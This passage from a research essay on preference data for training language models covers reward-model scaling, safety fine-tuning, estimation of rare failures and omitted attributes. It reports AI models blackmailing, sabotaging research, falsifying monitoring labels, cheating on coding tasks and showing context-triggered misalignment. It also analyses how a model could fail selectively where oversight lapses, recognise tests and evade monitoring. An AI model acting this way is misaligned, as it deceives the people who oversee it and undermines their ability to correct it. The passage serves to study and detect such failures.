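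The same feature can also have opposite effects in different settings. Flippant jokes made answers more likely to win on Reddit and Arena but less likely to win in the safety-focused HH-RLHF. Mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning in Community Alignment by 34 percentage points, although three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues concluded from the examples that sustainability was irrelevant to those questions. A reward model could instead learn to penalise any mention of it. Representing people's real preference would take at least two weights, one for questions where sustainability is relevant and one for the rest.

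Disagreement between people makes smaller dimensions hard to detect. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), trained annotators who judged personalised answers agreed only moderately with one another, and reward models' scores correlated with human ratings at only about 0.3. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected many judgements of the same pairs of open-ended answers, and for some pairs the votes were spread almost evenly over all the options. The 32 features that recover two thirds of a reward model's predictive gain therefore recover two thirds of what that model could find in noisy choices, and we don't know how much of people's actual preferences this represents.

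*From Weights to Words* (2026) provides some direct evidence of a long tail. It describes choices between chatbot answers using 15 named dimensions. The largest, practicality, accounts for 2.5% of the variance, and the fourth, structure, for less than 1%. Using dimensions with names people can understand reduces the variance captured. Practicality captures only 29% as much as the best single direction would, but even that direction would account for only about 9%.

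### Small components can matter

A serious moral distinction can explain very little of the data, just as self-preservation can in the tables of model behaviour. Suppose 1% of comparisons depend on whether an answer would help someone commit a violent crime, and a reward model gets 95% of these right. Without that dimension, it would get 50% of them right by chance, and its overall accuracy would fall by 0.01 × (0.95 − 0.5), or 0.45 percentage points. The results of Bose and colleagues varied by about one percentage point between runs, so a loss of this size would be easy to miss.

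Similarly, in the Arena data, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 points, and many winning answers contained toxic material. When Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on these votes, it picked the right answer in only 8.9% of safety tests, below the 25% expected from guessing. Reversing the 1,000 votes where the refusal feature was strongest raised the figure to 46.2%. Accuracy on other subjects, such as mathematics and following instructions, changed by no more than the margin of error, so tests of those subjects would not have revealed the problem.

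Safety also fits poorly into a few large components. Luo and colleagues found that in Gemma, ordinary chat relied mainly on the first few components, but the weights for safety were spread fairly evenly over all 100. Principal components improved accuracy on humour from 69.0% to 97.5%. On safety, their accuracy was 78.3%, slightly below the 80.0% from random directions.

### Simple judgements about rich concepts

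One reply is that a preference with few dimensions can still be deep, because a single weight can point to a rich concept the model already has, as with the direction for "elephant".

Two studies of reward models offer some evidence that human choices can draw on concepts much richer than length or layout. *SparseRM* (2025) searched a Gemma model for the features that best separate preferred from rejected answers on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Four of the top ten concerned whether a statement was correct, including one for "WRONG, untrue remarks". *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) found a feature for ethical considerations, such as privacy and respect, that was more active in answers people preferred.

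The labels on such features are only approximate, because they summarise the passages that activate a feature most. A feature labelled "untrue remarks" may respond to the tone of a correction as well as to falsehood. Preference data can also pick out a clear concept and still lead a reward model to score it wrongly. The reward model trained on the Arena votes learned to score refusals of harmful requests too low, even though language models represent refusal well.

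## How much preference data has been enough in practice?

A few hundred thousand carefully checked comparisons have been enough to train a strong general-purpose reward model. Much smaller datasets have improved a model's behaviour on dozens of tests at once, but these mostly consisted of example answers, grading criteria or written principles instead of comparisons. More data keeps helping with judgements that have a right answer but does little for matters of taste.

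### From hundreds to millions

In the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, simulated robots learned to move using about 700 human comparisons, and agents learned Atari games using about 5,500. In 2022, OpenAI trained the reward model for InstructGPT, its instruction-following model, on about 33,000 prompts, with labellers ranking four to nine answers to each. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 in 2023.

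By 2025 the largest public datasets held tens of millions of pairs, mainly because developers had stopped asking a person to judge each one. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) made 15 million comparisons from votes on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange by pairing answers to the same question that had different vote totals. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million pairs from public sources and trained on 26 million of them. People checked only part of the first million or so, and AI models selected the rest. At five minutes a pair, one person would need about 1,100 working years to judge 26 million pairs.

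Newer public projects often use less preference data. *RightDiff* (2026) describes a reward model trained on 55,000 pairs from a pool of about 109,000 that a large Qwen model had annotated. Some projects collect no comparisons from annotators. *WildReward* (2026) describes reward models that learn from users' ordinary conversations with AI models and do about as well as conventional ones. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) presents a reward model for images that learns to score a real caption above an altered copy.

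### Which judgements improve with data

The quality of the comparisons can matter more than the number. Liu and colleagues tested this on an early version of their dataset, which had 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the starting model, while adding checked pairs kept raising its scores. About 290,000 checked pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

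The flat curve suggests that the unchecked labels were wrong in consistent ways, for instance by favouring longer answers, so adding more of them repeated the same error. Random mistakes cannot easily explain why the unchecked pairs were useless, because such mistakes slow learning without stopping it.

Wang and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on their forum votes and tracked three kinds of judgement.

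| Kind of judgement | Example | Effect of more data |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Spotting a polished answer that is off-topic or contains a planted error | Steady improvement at every model size |
| Objective | Picking the correct solution to a coding or mathematics problem | Steady improvement for the largest model, none for the smallest |
| Subjective | Predicting which chatbot answer people or GPT-4 preferred | Little or no improvement at any size |

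Part of the problem with subjective judgements is style. During training, the models came to rely less on length and formatting, but many of the people and AI judges whose preferences were used in the tests still favoured long, heavily formatted answers. After correcting for style, the largest model did better than the medium one, but performance still did not improve with more data. Wang and colleagues suspect that other conflicts of taste remain.

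Their models also learned to favour length, an easy feature, long before they learned harder ones. Early in training, they picked the better answer 82% of the time when it was the longer of the two, but only 57% of the time when it was the shorter. Accuracy then barely changed when the better answer was longer, but grew with the logarithm of the amount of data when it was shorter. A developer who looked only at early accuracy might conclude that preferences had one main dimension, length, and miss the features the model had yet to learn.

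Some of what the models learned applied across subjects. A model trained only on votes about mathematics questions predicted people's choices between general chatbot answers with 62.9% accuracy, against 62.8% for one trained on votes from the whole site. This is consistent with a few shared qualities making answers good in every field. But guessing would score 50%, so both models missed most of what drives those choices.

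### Do the curves suggest few dimensions?

The most careful scaling study points to something more complicated than a few simple features. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller reward models on these. Each small model then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to new prompts, and the large model scored its picks. With M comparisons, the improvement over an average answer closely followed

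a + b√(log M)

where a and b are constants fitted to the results. The pattern persisted when they added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels.

Their explanation treats the answers' true scores as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and a model has no reason to think any other answer is better than average. So the most it can do is pick the best of those 2M, which on average is no more than

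σ√(2 log 2M)

above the mean. With 600 comparisons this limit is 3.8 standard deviations, and with 300,000 it is 5.2. Five hundred times as much data therefore raises the limit by little more than a third.

This argument doesn't involve dimension, because in it a comparison between two answers provides no information about a third. If preferences were a weighted sum of a few known features, the gains would come much sooner. If answers' scores have a standard deviation of one point, then by the 4d/n formula from the section on sample complexity, 600 comparisons would give about 98% of the possible improvement for ten features, and 30,000 would give about 97% for a thousand. On the fitted curve, by contrast, a third of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons comes after the first 30,000.

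The slow growth is evidence against a simple preference over features that the model already represents well. It doesn't show that preferences have a huge number of dimensions, because a preference with few dimensions but an irregular shape could also take this long to learn. Aouad and colleagues enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so their smallest dataset covered two prompts and their largest covered a thousand. Much of the improvement may have come from the wider range of subjects. They compared their formula only with three other curves that keep rising, so they did not test whether one that levels off would fit as well.

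### Small datasets that went far

The best-known early success with little data is LIMA, a 65-billion-parameter model from 2023. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned it on 1,000 carefully chosen example conversations, without any comparisons, and people judged its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases. They concluded that a model learns nearly everything in pretraining and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it a style. Raghavendra and colleagues narrowed this claim in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), finding that performance on tasks such as mathematics and coding kept rising as they added examples. LIMA was also weaker on safety than on style, responding safely to only six of ten malicious prompts.

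Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, trained a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters using only 66 short statements from personality questionnaires. They trained it to disagree with statements such as "I insult people" while an automatic adversary altered its activations to push it towards agreeing. None of the statements involved a dangerous request, but the trained model refused almost all harmful requests, including those disguised by five methods for getting around safety training. The standard version of this technique trains on explicitly harmful requests and uses 75 times as many examples.

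A simpler explanation is that the model learned to say no. By default, Merzouk and colleagues trained only on undesirable statements, so the right answer was always to disagree. The model also went from refusing 53% of harmless requests that sound alarming to refusing 66%. A habit of saying no probably explains some of the effect but not all, because the standard technique reached similar safety only by refusing 99% of such requests.

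The broadest result comes from OpenAI. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning data with realistic conversations that tested traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction, each with criteria for grading the answer. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 independent tests than a model given the same amount of training without this data, and its scores were 9.1 percentage points higher on average across all 53. Thirty improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

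Two further experiments help explain the result. In one, the 5% consisted only of health conversations, yet the model improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating on coding tasks. In the other, Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the original conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the chosen traits. None of the ten tests they checked improved significantly, so the gains came from what the graders rewarded, not the topics of the conversations. The model trained on the chosen traits did refuse more often, but it also scored better on 19 of 20 tests when they counted only questions that neither model refused.

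Jagadeesh and colleagues' data only modestly supports their suggestion that alignment may be "relatively low-dimensional". Across OpenAI models, the average correlation between alignment tests was 0.107, compared with 0.54 in Petrova and Burden's study. The first principal component accounted for 28% of the variance, compared with the 15% to 21% expected by chance. Even 5% could still mean a great many graded answers in a large training run.

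### Reasons instead of demonstrations

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found that the content of training examples can matter far more than their number. In fictional scenarios that gave it a motive, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes blackmailed people, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. The researchers tried to stop this with several kinds of fine-tuning data.

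| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the model explaining its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set with explanations | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice data looks least like the test, because the user faces the dilemma and the model only comments on it. Training on it still worked as well as training on a dataset 28 times as large, and the resulting model also did best on a broader test of misaligned behaviour. One possible reason is that a model that behaves well in a scenario might value honesty or might not have noticed the chance to cheat, and a response that explains its reasoning rules out more of these possibilities. Anthropic gives a similar reason for another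 of its methods, in which a model reads documents about its intended principles before it sees any demonstrations.

In the last step of producing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to follow the relevant part of its constitution, a long document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave. Misalignment was 19% without this step and 1% with it. The small dataset therefore drew on a lot of human thought that its token count doesn't measure.

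### What AI feedback adds

AI models wrote or graded most of the data in these recent experiments, and *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) notes that preference data now often relies on AI judges. The main reason is cost. Suppose a person is paid $30 an hour and spends five minutes on each comparison, while an AI judge reads 2,000 tokens per comparison at $1 per million. At these invented prices, each comparison costs $2.50 with a person and a fifth of a cent with an AI judge, so 26 million comparisons would cost $65 million with people and $52,000 with AI judges.

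What the AI judge cannot supply is knowledge of human preferences that it lacks. Suppose its view of the gap between two answers differs consistently from people's by a typical amount b. With d features and n comparisons, the squared error is then about

b² + 4d/n

More comparisons shrink only the second term. If b is half a point and there are ten features, even unlimited AI comparisons are no more accurate than 160 human ones.

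Liu and colleagues found something similar when they compared ways of checking their data. Checking by language models alone raised the reward model's average score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while human checking raised it by 2.3. Language models that were shown similar pairs people had already judged raised the score by 0.9 points more than language models alone. In a separate test, people who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points, while those who had detailed guidelines, search engines and AI assistants raised it by 3.2.

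An AI judge can also share the fault that developers want to fix. Kutasov and colleagues tried using the preference model from Anthropic's training at the time to choose good examples. This worked even less well than the plain demonstrations that left misalignment at 15%. They think the preference model, like Claude itself, was poor at judging how to behave in such scenarios. They generated the advice data with Claude Sonnet 4 because the more capable Claude Opus 4 was more prone to the misbehaviour they were trying to remove.

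AI feedback is most useful for applying a standard that people have already written down, such as the constitution. A person can state a principle once and a model can apply it to a million answers, but the model's judgements will probably miss whatever the principle leaves out.

### Why a little data can be enough

The usual explanation, which fits the persona selection model, is that pretraining supplies the dimensions and later data only selects a point in the space they define. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, model a similar process as a network of links between possible answers. Pretraining links answers that the model treats as similar, and each human comparison adds a link between the two answers compared. The reward model in effect compares any two other answers by following a path between them, and its uncertainty depends on the links along that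 path. If pretraining provides many strong links, a few comparisons can inform the scores of many answers.

WorldPM directly tests whether earlier learning reduces the need for data. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a 72-billion-parameter model on human preference datasets of different sizes, with and without prior training on forum votes. With 7,000 comparisons, the prior training raised accuracy at choosing between pieces of code from 60.8% to 69.3%. With 800,000, it raised accuracy only from 72.2% to 73.5%. The model had apparently learned from the forum votes much of what it would otherwise have needed to learn from the larger dataset.

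But models may lack some of the dimensions people use, or represent them poorly. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (Li, Teng and colleagues, 2026) examined how 23 models represent everyday actions that people had rated on ten moral categories, such as care, harm, loyalty and betrayal. A weighted sum of the models' activations could recover at most about a third of the variation in these ratings. In 18 of the models, typical examples of care and harm lay in similar directions. This may be partly because both involve people in need or in pain, but a model that selects a point on a care–harm axis needs to tell the two ends apart.

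The same study shows that a large dataset can teach a model the right judgements without making it safer. Li and colleagues turned 251,334 human moral judgements into comparisons and trained four models on them with direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model. The models learned to give the right moral verdict roughly 70% to 78% of the time, but became easier to manipulate. For one Qwen model, the share of successful attacks rose from 26% to 38%. Using the judgements instead to rearrange the model's internal representations, so that actions people judged alike lay closer together, reduced the share to 15%. The comparisons taught the models to answer moral questions, which is apparently separate from being disposed to refuse harmful requests.

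### What good averages can miss

A less hopeful reading is that small datasets fix only common behaviour, which is what most tests measure. The models did learn more than how to pass tests that resembled their training, since training on health conversations reduced cheating on coding tasks and training on advice about dilemmas reduced blackmail. But particular failures can remain even when average behaviour improves. After the health training, the model's score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.14 to only 0.40, where 1 is perfect.

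Gains also look smaller in realistic conditions. Sixteen of Jagadeesh and colleagues' 53 tests used data from real users' conversations. The model improved on 14 of these, but by an average of 3.6 points, well under half the average for all 53. This may be because models behave better when they recognise a test, or because ordinary conversations leave less room for improvement.

A reward model's overall score may not show how well it does on specific tasks. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* describes two reward models, trained on separate halves of the same data, that tied on the main benchmark but differed by 6.4 points at judging whether answers contained invented details. In Wang and colleagues' experiments without forum training, the 72-billion-parameter model predicted people's choices better after fine-tuning on 800,000 comparisons than on 7,000 (68.1% against 64.8%), but on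 one test of harmlessness its accuracy was 60.5% with the larger dataset and 69.4% with the smaller. The two datasets came from different sources, so size may not be the cause. Still, a developer who looked only at the first score would have chosen the model that did worse on harmlessness.

Anthropic's effort to stop its models from blackmailing people is the clearest example. The company trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in its blackmail test, and the rate fell almost to zero. In situations far from that training, the model still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on those scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out harmful behaviour that their tests miss, even in the later model. In July 2026, Anthropic published case studies of leading models from several developers that had sabotaged code, assisted fraud or falsified the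 labels used to monitor AI systems.

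## Can the data cover rare behaviour?

Random samples of ordinary conversations can't cover behaviour that occurs once in a million conversations. A developer would have to check about three million of them for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Preference data can still reduce such behaviour if the behaviour comes from a trait that also affects everyday answers, or if a targeted search can find the situations that trigger it.

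### Why component analysis misses rare behaviour

Record a behaviour as 1 when it occurs and 0 when it doesn't. If it occurs with probability p, its variance is

p(1 − p)

A behaviour that occurs on half of all prompts has a variance of 0.25. A behaviour that occurs on one prompt in 1,000 has a variance of 0.000999, about 250 times smaller. Principal component analysis keeps the directions with the most variance, so it will normally discard the rarer behaviour, however harmful it is.

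Factor analysis usually rescales every behaviour to the same variance, but this doesn't help much. Suppose the rare behaviour occurs only in answers that also show a common one, which appears in half of all answers. No closer link is possible between behaviours with such different frequencies, yet their correlation is only

√(p / (1 − p)) = 0.03

The common behaviour accounts for 0.1% of the variation in the rare one, and an analyst would conclude that the two were unrelated.

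Most tables of behaviour scores are unlikely to record rare behaviour. Domingues and colleagues used roughly 400 test items for each behaviour. If one prompt in 1,000 triggers a behaviour, a random set of 400 prompts has a 67% chance of containing no trigger. The low factor counts reported for model behaviour therefore describe common behaviour.

### How many conversations it takes

The chance that n independent conversations all miss a behaviour with probability p is

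(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

If the probability p of a behaviour appearing in a conversation is one in a million, a sample of a million conversations will miss it 37% of the time. Reducing the chance of a miss to 5% requires a sample size n for which np equals ln 20, or about 3, which here means about three million conversations.

| Failure rate | Conversations for a 95% chance of seeing one | Failures in a billion conversations |
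|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 10 |

Measuring a failure rate takes more data than seeing one failure does. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that it takes 10 million runs to measure a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of 10% of the rate.

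Comparisons are no more efficient, because a judge can express a preference about a behaviour only if one of the two answers shows it. If one answer in a million shows the behaviour, five million random pairs contain about ten useful comparisons. Estimating one dimension well takes 400 useful comparisons, by the earlier figure, which would require 200 million pairs.

AI judges make some of this affordable. At the invented prices in the previous section, checking three million conversations costs $7.5 million with people and $6,000 with AI judges. At a failure rate of one in a million, an AI judge that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000 would raise about 3,000 false alarms alongside three real cases, and people could sort through all the flagged conversations. At a failure rate of one in a billion, finding three real cases would take three billion conversations and raise about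 three million false alarms.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tested how well large samples predict failures. They took the openings of real ChatGPT conversations and had a new model write the next reply, analysing about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 20 kinds of misbehaviour and three of the releases. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same, although they were better for most of the rates that changed substantially. The worst forecast, for how often a model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, was wrong by a factor of 21.

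Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a sample of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. The chance of catching it is about 10%.

### The long tail

Rare situations can together make up a large share of use. Suppose a developer sorts conversations into kinds, such as "a carer asks about a double dose at night", and labels a sample of them. The unseen share, or missing mass, is the probability that the next conversation is of a kind absent from the labelled sample.

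A simple formula estimates this share from the sample itself. If N₁ kinds appear exactly once among n conversations, the estimate is

unseen share ≈ N₁ / n

If 600 kinds of conversation appear exactly once among 10,000 labelled conversations, about 6% of new conversations will be of an unlabelled kind. This estimate is the number of kinds seen once divided by the number of labelled conversations, n. A kind with probability q appears exactly once with probability nq(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n gives q(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹, the chance that n − 1 conversations all miss this kind and the next one belongs to it. Adding this up over all kinds gives the expected unseen share after n − 1 conversations.

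This is the Good–Turing estimator. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) traces it to I. J. Good and Alan Turing's wartime work on the Enigma ciphers, and uses it to decide which source to query next in a search for new items. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) shows that the chance of the unseen share exceeding its average by more than ε is at most e^(−ε²n), where n is the number of conversations. For 10,000 conversations and an ε of two percentage points, this bound is under 2%. For an ε of one in a million, it takes about three trillion conversations to bring the bound down to 5%.

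Even when we know what share of conversations are of an unlabelled kind, that share can be hard to eliminate. Suppose there are a million kinds of conversation, and the second most common is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. After 10,000 labelled conversations, 47% of new ones are of an unlabelled kind. After 100,000 the share is 31%, and after a million it is still 15%. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) warns that a slowdown in new discoveries "does not mean exhaustion", and cites an analysis which suggested that Shakespeare knew at least 35,000 words beyond those in his surviving works.

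The estimate also depends on how the developer groups the conversations. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies Good–Turing to samples from language models and groups them by shared words. Paraphrases then count as different kinds, which raises the estimate. Broad groups such as "medicine" lower it and can hide a medical situation in which the model fails. A model that has learned a general rule may behave well in unlabelled situations, so they aren't necessarily dangerous.

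### Forecasting from smaller samples

A model that answers a test query safely once may still answer it unsafely another time, because language models choose their words partly at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested several models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of them when it gave only its most likely answer, but it complied at least once with 74% when it answered each request 10,000 times.

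In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these small probabilities to predict failures that testers haven't yet seen. They measure the probability p that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour, then track how the highest values of p grow with the number of queries, n. In their data, −log(−log p) for the riskiest query rises roughly in a straight line with log n, so each tenfold increase in n shrinks −log p by about the same factor.

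Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries fails with probability 10⁻⁴, and the riskiest of 1,000 fails with probability 10⁻³. The size of the exponent has shrunk from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. If it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest of 10,000 will fail with probability 10^(−2.25), or 0.6%, and the riskiest of 100,000 with probability 10^(−1.69), or 2%. The developer would therefore expect a 2% failure rate on some query, even though no query tested so far fails more than 0.1% of the time.

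Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. They also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers under different instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average. That test used multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect what a model does when it can act freely.

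The method assumes that future queries come from the same source as the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users change their habits or attackers adapt. They also extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000, and each forecast uses only the ten riskiest queries. If none of the test queries resemble a behaviour's trigger, those ten provide no evidence of the behaviour.

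### Estimating very small probabilities

Importance sampling makes the rare event more common, then corrects for having done so. If samples come from a distribution q instead of the true distribution p, the estimate is the average of

(p(x) / q(x)) × (1 if x shows the behaviour, 0 otherwise)

For example, if a particular failure is 1,000 times as likely under q, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. Angell and colleagues sampled from altered versions of each model that were more willing to answer harmful requests, and matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

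Another approach divides a rare event into several less rare ones. If a tester keeps the worst tenth of the answers, generates similar cases, keeps the worst tenth of those, and so on, six rounds reach an event with a probability of one in a million. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used this approach on 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations. They measured how often the models produced extremely long answers and, for ten of the models, how often they repeated themselves. Their prompts came from an artificial distribution, so the results allow comparisons between models but don't show how often real users would see these failures.

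These methods still need to find examples of the failure. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for methods that could estimate a rare output's probability without finding an example of it. They tested them on small models, using tokens with true probabilities from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Each method was limited to about 65,000 runs of the model, while establishing the true probabilities took 4.3 billion. One method split the model's activations into two parts and treated the parts as independent, so it could combine 65,000 samples of each into 4.3 billion artificial cases, none of which had to come from a real prompt.

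Importance sampling was more accurate in these tests, but Wu and Hilton give an example where it must fail, the hash function SHA-256. SHA-256 scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output. The probability of that output is still easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random. If a dangerous behaviour had an equally obscure trigger, no search could feasibly find it, but an estimate based on the network's internal structure might still reveal the behaviour.

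Preference data has not yet been shown to cover rare behaviour. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that searches over prompts often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens, while the recombination method tended to overestimate them. Their own method was often more accurate, but they too tested only single-token behaviours in models with one to four layers.

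### Misalignment that depends on context

Sometimes a behaviour is rare only because its trigger is rare. Dubiński and colleagues tested GPT-4o models trained on both insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. On standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of the models' answers were misaligned. When the prompt asked for the answer in a code-like format, 22% of the answers from one group of models were misaligned.

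If one conversation in 100,000 contains such a cue, misaligned answers occur in about two conversations in a million. A random sample would need about 1.4 million conversations for a 95% chance of including a misaligned answer. A tester who knew the cue could put it in every conversation and would need about a dozen.

Learned conditional behaviour can also survive safety training. Dubiński and colleagues trained misaligned models on a further 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. Misalignment almost disappeared on the standard questions, but it was about ten times as common with the coding cue, at 0.41%. The cues can also be hard to guess. In other experiments, models showed misalignment when told to be truthful, or when given instructions that meant the opposite of those in the training data.

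Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models can learn "conditional personas", which appear only in certain contexts. This weakens the premise that a model's factors stay the same in deployment. Comparisons from ordinary conversations would then show where the model's usual persona falls on each factor, but would reveal little about its conditional personas.

### When the model chooses its failures

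Theorems about learning usually guarantee good behaviour in all but a small fraction ε of cases. UK AISI points out that standard learning theory treats these failures as randomly distributed, but that in the worst case for safety, an advanced model can control where they occur.

Suppose the allowed failure rate ε is one in a million and the model has a billion conversations, including 1,000 critical ones where it could, for example, sabotage safety research without anyone noticing. The guarantee allows about 1,000 failures. If they fall at random, the expected number in critical conversations is 0.001, so there will almost certainly be none. But the guarantee would still hold if the model failed selectively, in all 1,000 critical conversations.

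A model with the goal of avoiding correction would have reason to choose this way. UK AISI's *Probabilistic Methods*, another part of the institute's research agenda, describes systems that misbehave only in the very rare cases where human supervision will predictably fail. More comparisons of the same kind would not help much, because judges either never see these cases or judge them wrongly. Continuing to train the model while people use it reduces the mismatch between training and deployment, but UK AISI notes that this limits only the average error and could still allow individual errors.

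To behave like this, a model would have to recognise when it was safe to misbehave. Current models are already good at recognising ordinary tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations were tests, it classified as tests at least 98.9% of the examples from each traditional evaluation, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of conversations replayed from real use. Replays are therefore much harder to distinguish from real conversations than traditional tests are. However, old conversations can't contain opportunities to misbehave that arise only when a new model gets new tools.

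None of this shows that current models strategically choose when to fail. The cues in the experiments by Dubiński and colleagues were left over from training, and a model that can identify a test when asked may not act on that knowledge. But a guarantee that assumes failures are random gives no protection against a model that chooses when to fail.

### Common traits and directed search

The sampling arithmetic assumes that a model must learn about each rare behaviour separately, but a rare act may be an extreme expression of a common trait. Suppose a model's inclination to deceive varies between conversations along a bell curve. The model tells a small lie when the inclination is more than two standard deviations above average, which happens in 2.3% of conversations, and commits sabotage when it is more than 4.75 above, which happens in one in a million. If training against small lies lowers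 the average by one standard deviation, lies become 17 times rarer and sabotage about 230 times rarer, even though the training data contained no sabotage.

Some evidence fits the idea that rare failures are extreme versions of common ones. Angell and colleagues used a single direction in each model's activations to make harmful answers more common across many requests, and their estimates for one set of requests helped to predict the risk from others. Jones and colleagues also found smooth curves, as one would expect if the idea were right. But self-preservation fell outside the main factors in the studies of model behaviour, so reducing ordinary dishonesty might not affect how a model responds to shutdown.

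Directed search is useful even if there is no common trait, because rare failures often cluster. Kim and colleagues gave models about 100,000 versions of each of several school mathematics problems. In one problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures came from versions that contained the fraction 2/7. They measured failure rates with up to 156 times fewer runs by learning to sample more from the versions that caused failures. Once a search has found a trigger, a developer can use it to generate as many answers as the judges can compare, and training the behaviour away takes no more data than it would for a common one.

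The clusters in those problems were easy to find because each problem had only a few parts that could change, whereas real conversations have no such list of parts. Jones and colleagues warn that searches can turn up failures too rare to matter in practice and miss others by looking in the wrong place. Wu and Hilton add that training a model against failures found by one search method generally protects it only weakly against failures found by another.

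### Telling the cases apart

If a rare act comes from a common trait, training on the common behaviour alone should make the rare act less frequent, even in the situations most likely to trigger it. Developers can test this by leaving those situations out of the training data and measuring how often the act occurs in them before and after training. Dubiński and colleagues found that good examples from ordinary conversation reduced but didn't eliminate misalignment in prompts with the coding cue, which suggests a partly shared cause.

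If the act depends on a separate trigger, forecasts from small samples should fail abruptly. A developer could test this by using the first 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the worst of 100,000 will be, then running all 100,000. A result far above the forecast would suggest that the smaller sample had missed a trigger, and the developer could look for what the worst queries had in common.

To detect strategic behaviour, developers need to compare failures the model chose with failures it did not. They could plant bad answers among the conversations to see how many their monitoring misses, then have experts carefully audit a random sample of real conversations, including ones the monitoring had passed. Suppose the monitoring misses 10% of the planted answers, but misses six of the ten real failures that the audit finds. If the planted answers were as subtle as the real ones, the monitoring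 would miss six or more of the ten by chance only about once in 7,000 tries. However, if a behaviour occurs once in a million conversations, developers would have to audit about ten million conversations to find ten real failures.

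## What happens to the dimensions the data leaves out?

Training can push qualities that the data leaves out to their worst possible level if lowering them helps the model score better on the qualities the data covers. A quality can affect every answer and still be missing from the comparisons, because the paired answers never differ in it or the judges don't notice it. Anyone who hopes that a little preference data will be enough is assuming that such omissions are harmless.

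### The omitted-attribute theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, imagine a person who cares about L attributes of the world and a robot whose goal, called the proxy, includes only J of them (J < L). More of any attribute is better, and each has a lowest possible value. Resources are too limited for the robot to raise every attribute at once, but it can free resources by lowering some of them.

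They prove that if the robot keeps improving the proxy until it settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. That would increase the proxy, so the state could not have been final.

For example, suppose an assistant has 320 words to answer a question about a medicine. It divides them between the answer itself, its doubts about the answer, and warnings about side effects. Doubling the words spent on any of these adds one point of value:

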